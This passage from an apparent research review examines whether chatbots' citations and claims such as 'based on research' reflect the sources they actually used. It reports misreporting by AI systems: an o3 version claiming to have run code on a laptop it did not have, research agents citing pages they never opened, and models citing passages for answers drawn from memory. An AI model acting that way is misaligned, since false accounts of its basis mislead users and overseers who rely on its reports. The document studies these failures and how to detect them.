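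Some experimental evidence supports his worry. In their review of earlier work, Biswas and Lin cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025) as showing that citations can increase trust even when the support behind them is weak. They cite another, by Kim and colleagues (2025), as evidence that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers. Both results could hold if sources help the readers who open them but only reassure the rest.

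Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can also make people rely more on an AI system without improving the decisions they make with it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that the value of an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to use. A reader can read "because zinc stops the virus from multiplying" in a second, but needs much longer to check whether it is true.

Biswas and Lin studied how users outside the laboratory replied to chatbots' answers. A language model labeled each reply as *checking* if the user asked a question such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", *challenging* if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and *accepting* if the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer. Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of the replies, and accepting made up the other 71.3%. A human coder who reviewed samples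 of the labels agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels.

The 71.3% figure doesn't show how many users failed to check, because the records don't include clicks. A user who opened the link, read the page and was satisfied looks the same in the records as one who believed the answer at once. The study also left out answers that received no reply, so it doesn't count someone who read about zinc and bought lozenges without replying.

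Conversations also varied widely around the average. Biswas and Lin examined 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges. In the most sceptical tenth, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those about technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. This may be because people question answers more when they can quickly see a failure, such as code that doesn't run, but the study didn't test that explanation.

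Biswas and Lin found that users questioned answers with a web address more often than answers without one, the opposite of what one might expect if citations reassure people. Relative to accepting the answer, checking it was 73% more common and challenging it was 86% more common. Appeals to unnamed authority came with smaller increases, of 18% for checking and 7% for challenging. The study controlled for factors including topic, answer length and the platform or model.

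These associations come from non-randomised conversations, so they don't refute the experiments. A sceptical user may have asked for the link and stayed sceptical after getting it. A user may also have opened the link and returned with an objection. The experiments are better evidence of how a citation affects a reader's trust, but the conversations show that many users do push back, at least in words.

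When users question a claim inside the chat, however, they are relying on the same system that made it. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real was checking, in Biswas and Lin's sense, but the check did not reveal that they were fake.

### Asking the same question ten times

Another way to check an answer is to ask again and see whether it changes. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unstable Intelligence* with 719 hypotheses from business research. They asked ChatGPT ten times whether research had upheld each hypothesis, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5 mini 80% of the time in 2025. Guessing between true and false would give 50%, so the researchers put the 2025 accuracy at 60% after adjusting for chance, which corresponds to (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50).

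Even that is too generous. Some of the hypotheses had failed, meaning that the original studies found no significant support for them, and on these ChatGPT was right only 16.4% of the time in 2025. It called nearly all the others true. We can use the two figures to estimate how many of the 719 hypotheses had succeeded. Let s be that share, and suppose ChatGPT got every successful hypothesis right:

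0.80 = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.164

This gives s ≈ 0.76. If ChatGPT got some of the successful hypotheses wrong, s is higher. So a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%, and might have beaten ChatGPT.

ChatGPT answered "true" for about 84% of the hypotheses that failed, which matters more for judging its stated basis than its overall accuracy does. If its verdicts depended on what the research found, it should have answered "true" much more often for hypotheses that succeeded than for those that failed. But even if it answered "true" for every success, the gap would be only about 16 percentage points. The comparison is rough because it uses different hypotheses rather than the same hypothesis with its finding reversed. Still, it suggests that ChatGPT was likely to call a plausible-sounding hypothesis true whatever the research had found.

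The verdicts were also unstable. For more than a quarter of the hypotheses, at least one of the ten answers was wrong, and Particle News reports that some hypotheses received five verdicts of "true" and five of "false". A chatbot that changes its verdict like this may still have evidence behind its answers.

Suppose a model has learned from many papers that the evidence for a hypothesis is mixed, and so it answers "true" about 60% of the time and "false" the rest. The papers shaped those odds, even though each answer is chosen at random.

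Stability is no proof of a basis in research either. The program that always answers "true" is perfectly consistent, and has read nothing.

A five-five split between "true" and "false" does undermine the flat verdict. The literature on the hypothesis didn't change between the first query and the tenth, so it can't explain why the answers differed. If the chatbot had added "based on research" each time, five of the ten answers would have misreported what the research found. A user who asks only once can't know that the next answer might have been the opposite. Repeating the question can therefore give a user reason not to rely on a verdict, but it can't reveal where the verdict came from.

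### Checking a claim against the log

Some claims chatbots make about their actions are obviously false. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, even though it had no laptop.

A chatbot that says it read an article may well have a tool for opening web pages, so checking the claim means finding out whether it used the tool. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied this in *research agents*, which search the web, collect documents and write long reports with citations. They gave seven agents questions from four test sets. For the six agents whose steps they could follow, they counted how many of the links in each report the agent had opened.

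They also measured what they call *smoothing*, in which an agent draws a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than those documents warrant. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. GPT-5 then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion left out an important qualification or distorted the evidence more seriously. The table gives the results for ResearcherBench, the test set with the most reports.

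| Agent | Cited links it opened | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 217 of 294 (73.8%) | 55.2% |
| Sol 5.6 | 169 of 611 (27.7%) | 27.4% |
| Luna 5.6 | 95 of 496 (19.2%) | 28.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 34 of 1,458 (2.3%) | 59.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 12 of 1,277 (0.9%) | 51.5% |
| DR Tulu | 5 of 1,082 (0.5%) | 61.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | No record | 93.4% |

Sol and Luna are OpenAI models, and Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic models, all with web search added. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents. In 45 of its 65 reports, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. Sonnet 5 opened none in 44 of 65.

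Most of these agents link to many pages they haven't opened, though a reader who sees twenty links under a report will probably assume that the agent opened them all. If the reader doesn't open them either, it's possible that neither has looked at the full pages.

However, an unopened page can still have influenced the report. A search tool returns extracts along with its links, and for Luna the median extract was 585 characters long. If a search for zinc and colds returned a line from the Cochrane review saying that zinc may shorten a cold by about two days, that line could be enough for the chatbot to answer "yes". The chatbot could then truthfully say that it based its answer on something from the review, but not that it had read it. It might also never have seen the reviewers' warning that the evidence is of low certainty.

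The figures for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, 2.3% and 0.9%, may considerably understate how much the models saw. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues couldn't see how much of each page the model received from the search alone. They counted only pages that the agent then fetched in full.

Even with a detailed log, counting the wrong entries can give misleading results. With OpenAI's tool, the content of an opened page sometimes arrived inside the results of another request, so counting only explicit requests to open a page would have missed about three quarters of the openings. Gemini Deep Research returned a finished report with links but no record of its steps, so its page openings could not be counted.

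The smoothing scores are less reliable evidence than the counts of opened links. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and gave identical scores 58% of the time. GPT-5 matched the first person 56% of the time, about as often as the second person did. But the first person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored that high. Other models used as judges gave even higher scores. They agreed with the human scorer on the order of the three agents in that sample, with Luna smoothing least and Gemini most, so the ranking deserves more confidence than the percentages.

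One might hope that agents which open their sources would represent them better. The table doesn't show a simple pattern of that kind, since QUEST opened by far the most pages and still smoothed about twice as often as Luna and Sol. The agents differ in many other ways, though, so Singha Roy and colleagues also ran an experiment with Luna and Sonnet 5. They gave each model the full text of the documents that its own report had cited, turned off web search and had it write the report again. In some runs they also instructed it to keep its conclusions within what the sources established. The percentages are again for conclusions scoring 3 or more, over 61 questions:

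| What the model had | Luna 5.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

For one question, Luna compared LIMO and s1, two papers on training models to reason. With web search, it concluded that LIMO appeared stronger across a range of benchmarks. With the full papers in its context, it reported LIMO's higher scores but added that the two papers' evaluation methods differed, so the scores didn't establish that LIMO was better. Readers couldn't tell from the links under the first report that this caveat was missing.

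The reports changed when the models were given the full documents they had cited, which suggests that the original reports rested on less than their citations implied. However, a second run might have differed somewhat anyway, and the reports written from full documents were also longer. The documents by themselves helped only modestly. Both models still drew many conclusions that went too far, even though the documents contained the necessary qualifications.

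### What an opened page leaves unsettled

It is easier to refute a chatbot's stated basis by observation than to confirm it. If a chatbot claims to have relied on a paper that doesn't exist, or to have read a page that a complete log shows it never received, the claim is false and no experiment is needed. It is much harder to learn anything from a log that is consistent with the chatbot's claim.

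QUEST illustrates the difficulty. When it visits a page, it states a goal for the visit, and a separate model reads the text and returns an extract selected to suit that goal. QUEST might look for the effect of zinc on colds, receive the Cochrane review's estimate and conclude "yes" because of it, but it could also settle on "yes" from its weights and then visit the review to find something to cite. In both cases the log would show that it opened the review, and the report would cite the review correctly.

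A log showing that a chatbot opened the review before it wrote "yes" doesn't prove that it based its answer on the review either, because it might have written "yes" after opening almost anything. To test this, someone has to change what the review says and run the chatbot again.

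## Editing the retrieved documents: does the answer depend on the source it cites?

In its simplest form, the experiment of editing a document and asking again has three steps:

1. A system retrieves some passages, and the model answers a question from them, with citations.
2. The researchers choose a fact that appears in both the answer and the passages, such as a date, and replace it with a false one throughout the passages.
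3. The model answers the same question again, with the edited passages in its context.

If the new answer contains the false date, the model used the passages, because it could hardly have got that date from anywhere else. If it repeats the original date, the model relied on its memory, because the passages no longer contain that date. Some researchers add or hide text instead of changing a fact, and these variations measure rather different things.

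### Moving a citation with a few planted words

Wallat and colleagues, who distinguished correct citations from faithful ones, also tried to measure post-rationalisation. They reasoned that if a model cites a passage because it used that passage, adding a few irrelevant words to another passage shouldn't change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

They tested one model, Command R+, which has 104 billion weights and which the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each. Once it had answered, the researchers took a short statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different passage. Two stray words at the end of a passage don't tell anyone which penguin is the biggest. Even so, the model often cited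 the passage for that statement when it answered again:

- in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked the passage at random;
- in 57% when the passage was relevant to the question but the model hadn't cited it before;
- in 55% when the model had cited the passage for something else.

The paper's headline result is that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of citations that went to the planted words when the researchers put them where the model was most likely to cite them, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

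A misplaced citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read the answer in the right passage and then cited the wrong one. It may even choose its answer and its citation through partly separate processes, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines inside a model. Planting words therefore tests whether the citation matches the source the model used, but doesn't show what that source was.

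### What would have happened without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, they asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its context.

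Khan and Bhuyan also added a control. Some citations might go to the edited passage even without the planted words, so they ran the same context without those words and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | no words planted)

When the words are planted in a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the second term is zero by design. Removing the words restores the original context, and the software always picked the most probable token, so the model would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage. When the passage came from an unrelated question and contained no planted words, the model cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

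The control matters far more for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases, because the researchers had chosen them on that basis. After planting, it cited them somewhere in the new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, so that high rate isn't evidence that planting caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the rate attributable to planting was between 11% and 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the particular statement, so this problem doesn't undermine their 55%.

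The main results concern relevant passages that the model had not cited. The first column of figures is for the Qwen model, and the other three are for search agents that other researchers trained from it.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
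| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they label exploratory. The Qwen model's counts add up to 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%. Neither number is very informative, because the rate on HAGRID is five times the rate on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and produces longer answers, and the study can't show which of these differences lowers the rate.

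The three agents learned to search by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. This training didn't noticeably improve their citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch scored within a few points of the original model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and chance could explain all of these differences. R-Search was slightly worse on all four sets, but the difference was clear only on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages rather than letting them use the search skills they had learned. Still, the reward for a correct answer was the same whichever passage the agent cited, so there was little reason to expect better citations.

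Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, in all these results, a model that cites the edited passage may just be following instructions. The prompt told it to answer using only the numbered passages, and the planted words really are in the passage it cites. The Heath Ledger article was obviously the better source, but a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" has some relevance. Someone would have to read a sample of the cases to find out how often the planted words justify the citation, and Khan and Bhuyan haven't done so.

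### Changing the fact itself

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoided this ambiguity with the three-step design described at the start. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset. They replaced numbers, mostly dates, and by default moved each date by 18 to 40 years.

For a question about *Smokey and the Bandit*, the edited passages gave the year as 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1977 and cited three of those passages. For a question about the first iPhone, it took the false year from the edited passages and answered that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967.

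The table shows how often each model kept the original value. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Among the Qwen models, the share rises with size, although the evidence for this comes mostly from the smallest and largest models. A likely reason is that larger models remember more. Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages. After the edit, the model kept the original value in 13.2% of the cases where it could give that value unaided, compared with 2.9% of the cases where it couldn't. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B had a higher share than a Qwen model nearly twice as large. The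 study didn't test any model above 14 billion weights, so applying the trend to large commercial chatbots is guesswork.

The counts leave out the 19% to 24% of cases in which the answer contained neither the old value nor the new one. The method also works only when there is a number to change, which was true of about 70% of the ASQA answers but only 16.5% and 21.8% of answers in two other question sets. We therefore know little about claims without numbers, such as "zinc stops the virus from multiplying".

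### How the edit affects the result

Suppose we edit the zinc review so that zinc shortens colds by three days instead of two. A model might well repeat the new figure. If we change it to forty days, the model will probably ignore it, and rightly so. But the basis of the original answer was fixed before we made either edit, so our verdict about that answer shouldn't depend on how far we move the number.

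In practice, it affects the verdict a lot. Abbas and colleagues varied the distance for two of the models:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

They conclude that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they consider the smallest change the fairest. That seems right, though a small change can cause the opposite error. A model that first answered from memory might readily accept a date three years off, and the test would then wrongly indicate that the original answer came from the passages.

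Adding four worked examples of cited answers to Qwen2.5-7B's prompt raised the share from 5.4% to 12.6%. Giving the model ten passages instead of one made no clear difference.

An earlier version of the experiment was flawed because the researchers had edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might now give the year as 2029 in its text. If the model answered 2016, the test counted the answer as memory, even though the model could have read the year in the title. The researchers found the problem when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and 15 of those disagreements had this cause.

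Correcting the mistake cut the share from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, one of the other question sets, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. The error had also produced the apparent agreement across question sets, where the uncorrected figures were all between 12% and 22%. The researchers had at first taken that agreement for a stable finding.

The largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B, also flagged possible errors in some of the edited documents, which the design hadn't allowed for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and that the source might contain an error. It produced warnings like this in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, compared with five for Llama, one for Qwen2.5-7B and none for the smaller models. Even when the researchers moved dates by only two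 to five years, it produced 43.

Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the documents because they report the edited date. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory share from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither choice is quite satisfactory, since the model evidently drew on both the document and its memory. For a reader, these may be the best answers in the study, because they report what the document contains and warn that it may be wrong. But they complicate the experiment, because a model that detects the edit is no longer in an ordinary situation, and more capable models presumably detect edits more often.

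### What seeing a citation tells the reader

A reader might hope that a claim with a citation is less likely to have come from memory than a claim without one. Abbas and colleagues counted citations in both groups, so we can check. For Llama-3.1-8B the counts were:

| | Has a citation | No citation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim from memory** | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| **Claim from the documents** | 362 | 9 | 371 |
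| **Total** | 428 | 13 | 441 |

The total is 441 instead of 446 because the count leaves out five claims, apparently the five in which Llama objected to the text.

Before looking for a citation, the chance that a claim came from memory is 70/441, or 15.9%. If the claim has a citation, the chance is:

P(memory | cited) = 66 / (66 + 362) = 15.4%

The citation lowered the chance by half a percentage point. Llama cited something for 97.6% of document claims and 94.3% of memory claims, so it scores only 0.03 on the measure of tracking introduced earlier, where a perfect score is 1.

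The three largest Qwen models also cited something for 89% to 100% of their memory claims. The two smallest cited less often for both kinds of claim, probably because they were worse at following the citation format.

Citations are still useful because a reader can open the page and check whether it supports the claim. In this experiment, anyone who did so would have found the wrong date on the page. But outside the experiment, the page would usually contain the right date, and the reader couldn't tell that the model hadn't used it.

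### Why checking for support doesn't help

Developers often check citations automatically with an entailment model, a smaller language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such a checker could pick out the claims that came from memory. They measured how often it rated a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from a document. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than chance. Three other checkers did no better.

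Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, so the citation passes the check. This explanation works well for ordinary answers, in which even an ideal checker would find nothing wrong.

But that can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage, so each memory claim contradicted the source it cited. With Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passages contained the claimed year for none of the 35 memory claims, compared with 96.5% of the cited document claims. A checker that compared the years would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model instead gave the memory claims a higher average support score, 0.329 against 0.214. Presumably the score depended mostly on whether the sentence and the passage were about the same film, and little on the year.

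The checkers are meant to detect when a source contradicts a claim, and they failed to do so. A better checker could fix that, but it still wouldn't detect post-rationalised citations in ordinary use, because those citations do support their claims.

### Better detectors, and why they fall short

A more promising approach compares how probable the model finds a value with and without the documents. Let v be the value in question, q the question and d the retrieved passages:

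change = log P(v | q, d) − log P(v | q)

Suppose a model gives "1977" a probability of 0.90 without the passages and 0.95 with them. The natural log of the probability rises by only about 0.05, which suggests that the model had already learned the date in training. If the probability instead rises from 0.01 to 0.95, the log rises by about 4.6, and the passages must have supplied the date.

The best versions of this method compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one the model chose. They averaged 0.79 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Averaging over a whole sentence lowered the score to about 0.7, since only one or two of its tokens state the date. Methods that remove one passage at a time scored about 0.6. Probabilities measured only with the passages present were nearly useless, because the model then gives the date a high probability whether or not it could have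 produced it without them.

This last result also points to the main weakness of the approach, which is that it detects what information the model already had, and the model may not have used that information in its answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value unaided for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at claims whose original value the model could produce unaided, the score fell to 0.65.

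A score of 0.79 may sound respectable, but it doesn't make for a useful warning. Memory claims are rare, so even a fairly good detector mostly flags sound ones. At best, 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, which means that a system acting on the flags would mislabel more claims than it corrected. In general, if missing a memory claim is c times as bad as flagging a sound one, flags are worthwhile only when:

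share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing one is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 25%. Flagging would then reduce the total harm from errors by about a third for Qwen2.5-14B, but by 7% or less for every other model. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers told the detector which number to examine. When it had to search the whole answer, its score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Outsiders can't run this method on many commercial chatbots, because it needs probabilities that the developers don't release.

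Abbas and colleagues didn't test detectors that read a model's internal values, but Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They trained simple classifiers on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The classifiers identified whether an answer came from memory or from the passage with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. However, only one source was available in each training example. Either the model couldn't recall the name and the passage contained it, or the model knew the name and the researchers had removed it from the passage. The classifiers may therefore be detecting which source was available rather than which one the model used. They might also work when the model knows a fact that is also in the passage, but we would have no independent record of which source the model used, so we couldn't check.

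### Hiding what the model cites

We can test a citation by asking whether the cited material matters more to the answer than other material does. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that take in video and sound as well as text and images. It compared the sources a model cites with sources found by tracing the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of the input as it writes each token. OmniTrace adds up these weights for every second of a recording, or for every quoted passage or image from a document.

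High attention doesn't prove that a source mattered, so the researchers tested both sets of sources by hiding them. They replaced sound with silence, video with black frames and text with blank tokens, then measured how much less probable the model's own response became. They subtracted the effect of hiding the same number of randomly chosen pieces.

With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the traced material had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the cited material for audio, 1.7 times the effect for documents, and about the same effect for video. Some citations were plainly not reports of what the model had used, since 32 of the 120 audio responses that gave a time span repeated the one included in the instructions as a format example. Asking for citations also made the model worse at its task, with accuracy on video questions falling from 72.3% to 55.3%.

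Hiding the cited material still did more damage on average than hiding random material, so we shouldn't conclude that the model ignored what it cited. For another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited quotes and video seconds mattered more than the traced ones. Part of the reason may be that OmniTrace works badly on that model's documents, where it captured only about a quarter of the effect found by methods that hide pieces one by one. A citation that beats the tracing is therefore not necessarily a good one. On audio, though, all three models in the study cited material that mattered less than what the tracing found.

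### Why the rates disagree

These experiments seem to give very different answers to the same question, and an older study, *ClashEval* (2024), widens the range further. When a model's own answer was right and the document it was given was wrong, GPT-4o kept its own answer in 33% of cases and Claude Opus in 59%.

| Study | The change | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Words planted in a relevant, uncited passage | Citation goes to that passage | 57% |
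| Khan and Bhuyan | The same | The same | 2.9% to 18.6% |
| Abbas and colleagues | A number replaced in all passages | Answer keeps the old number | 1.2% to 15.7% |
| *ClashEval* | A document with a wrong answer | Answer follows the model's correct memory | 33% and 59% |

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. The similar ranges in the middle two rows are a coincidence. A model that took every answer from its documents but cited the wrong ones would have a high rate in the second row and a low one in the third. The *ClashEval* figures are high partly because they cover only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. The nearest equivalent for Qwen2.5-7B is the 13.2% of known values that it kept, not its overall rate of 8.2%.

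The first two rows are harder to reconcile, because both studies planted words in the same kind of passage and used Natural Questions, where Khan and Bhuyan found 14.0% for the original Qwen model. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted statement appeared again, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. This difference explains some of the gap, but not most of it. In Khan and Bhuyan's runs without planting, the chosen words appeared again in at least 60% of answers. If the same was true after planting, counting only those answers would raise the rate from 52 of 371 to at most 52 of 223, or about 23%. The rest of the gap may come from the model, the prompt or the choice of words to plant. Command R+ also predicts which documents to cite before it writes its answer, which the Qwen model doesn't do. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

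### When the document agrees with memory

In ordinary use, a retrieved page usually agrees with what the model learned in training, so the answer is again overdetermined, meaning that either source could have produced it alone. Changing a fact in the page makes the two sources conflict. If the answer then changes, this shows only that the page could have produced the original answer.

For 199 of Qwen2.5-7B's 425 claims (47%), the model couldn't give the value unaided and followed the edited passages. We can be fairly confident that the documents produced the original answers in these cases. For another 191 claims (45%), the model knew the value but still followed the edited passages. The test counts these as document claims, but memory may have produced some of the original answers. If it had produced all of them, the true share of memory claims would be over 50% instead of 8.2%. The data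 neither support nor rule out this extreme assumption.

Removing a passage instead of changing it doesn't solve the problem. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) examined four methods that score each passage by its contribution to an answer. They compared a model with a copy they had trained further on some of the material in the passages. With Llama 3 8B, the methods ranked the same passages quite differently for the two versions. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The methods also failed to identify which passages the trained copy had already learned.

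Trinh and colleagues regard this as a fault in the methods, because a passage that supports the answer should score highly whether or not the model has already learned its contents. Whether it is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the trained copy now answers from memory, a low score for the passage is correct. However, a passage gets the same low score if the model used it but could have answered without it.

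Edited documents may also differ from real ones in ways that affect how a model uses them. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that models made less use of supporting evidence in real retrieved text than in text generated for experiments. Abbas and colleagues edited real passages, but in one edited version an eleventh-century ruler founds the Seljuk Empire in 1866. A search would rarely return such a page, and a model that doesn't rely on it may still rely on an ordinary one.

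## Tracing remembered answers back to the training data

When a chatbot answers from its weights, only the texts it trained on can have informed the answer, so there is no retrieved document to edit. To run the same test on the claim "based on research and studies", someone would have to change the training data, retrain the model and repeat the question about zinc.

It isn't even obvious what the phrase claims in this case. It could mean any of these:

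- The training data included studies of zinc.
- The model would have answered differently if its developers had left those studies out.
- The model would have answered differently if the studies had found something else.

The presence of relevant studies in the training data is too weak a test of whether a chatbot based its answer on them. A corpus of several trillion tokens probably contains studies on almost everything, so nearly any answer would pass, including wrong ones.

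The other two readings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a corpus contains hundreds of news stories about zinc trials but not the trials themselves. Leaving out the trials would change nothing. But if the trials had found no benefit, the newspapers would have reported that instead, and the model might have learned to answer "no". Its answer would then depend on the trials indirectly, as most people's medical beliefs depend on research. This is the dependence readers care about, but testing it would mean rewriting everything written in response to the trials. Researchers therefore study what happens when they leave documents out, which is easier but still hard.

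### Training without the document

Testing one document's effect exactly takes a full training run, as *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) explains. That run must be identical to a second run except for one row in one batch of training text. The researchers confirmed that their paired models had exactly the same weights up to the step where the data differed. Nobody could repeat this for billions of documents. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking some attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours.

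Removing many documents at once is more practical. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added or removed documents relevant to particular facts, then trained models on the modified data. Adding documents generally helped the models learn the facts, and removing them generally made learning harder. But some models failed to learn a fact despite the extra documents, and some learned a fact even after the researchers had removed the relevant documents.

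*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) suggests why removal can fail. The researchers removed every Persian sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, but the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. It might have carried them over from English, but the researchers argue that traces of the facts remained in the Persian text. They had to remove every mention of a fact's subject to be reasonably sure that the model hadn't seen the fact.

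Here, that would mean removing everything about zinc. A model trained without that text might well stop saying "yes", but we would learn very little about the trials.

### Matching the wording

A much cheaper method is to search the training data for passages that share wording with the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool of that name which does this for the Allen Institute's Olmo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

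1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each.
2. It keeps the stretches made up of the rarest words, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer as a whole.

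The search is fast because the developers listed every position in the corpus in advance, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. On 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

In one example, an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found those words in the training data, and a user could open the document to get the original web page's address, which is useful for checking the claim. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

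A passage that matches a chatbot's answer may not have influenced it, because the model could have learned the same words from many other pages. The tool can also miss a passage that did influence the answer if the wording differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source first, because every new name broke up the match. The same problem would arise if a chatbot paraphrased a zinc trial.

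Text matching is better at ruling sources out than at confirming them. If a chatbot without web access says it learned something from a particular trial, and neither the trial nor any text about it is in the training data, the claim is false.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a document were left out of its training data, without retraining the model. The method comes from statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

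Let a be the answer, q the question, z a training document and N the number of training documents. Adding one more copy of z to the training data changes the log probability of the answer by roughly:

change in log P(a | q) ≈ (1/N) × ∇log P(a | q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how much a quantity would rise if each weight increased slightly. The last term is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. The first gradient is the direction that makes the answer more likely. Training on z made the answer more likely if the two directions agree, and less likely if they are opposed. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction, and H⁻¹ corrects for that. We reverse the sign to estimate the effect of leaving z out.

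H is too large to compute exactly because it has a row and a column for every weight, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues approximated it by treating the layers as independent and breaking each layer's part of H into smaller pieces. They also used only some of the layers and searched only a fraction of the training data. They examined models before post-training, so their estimates concern how an answer became available to the chatbot, not why the finished chatbot chose it.

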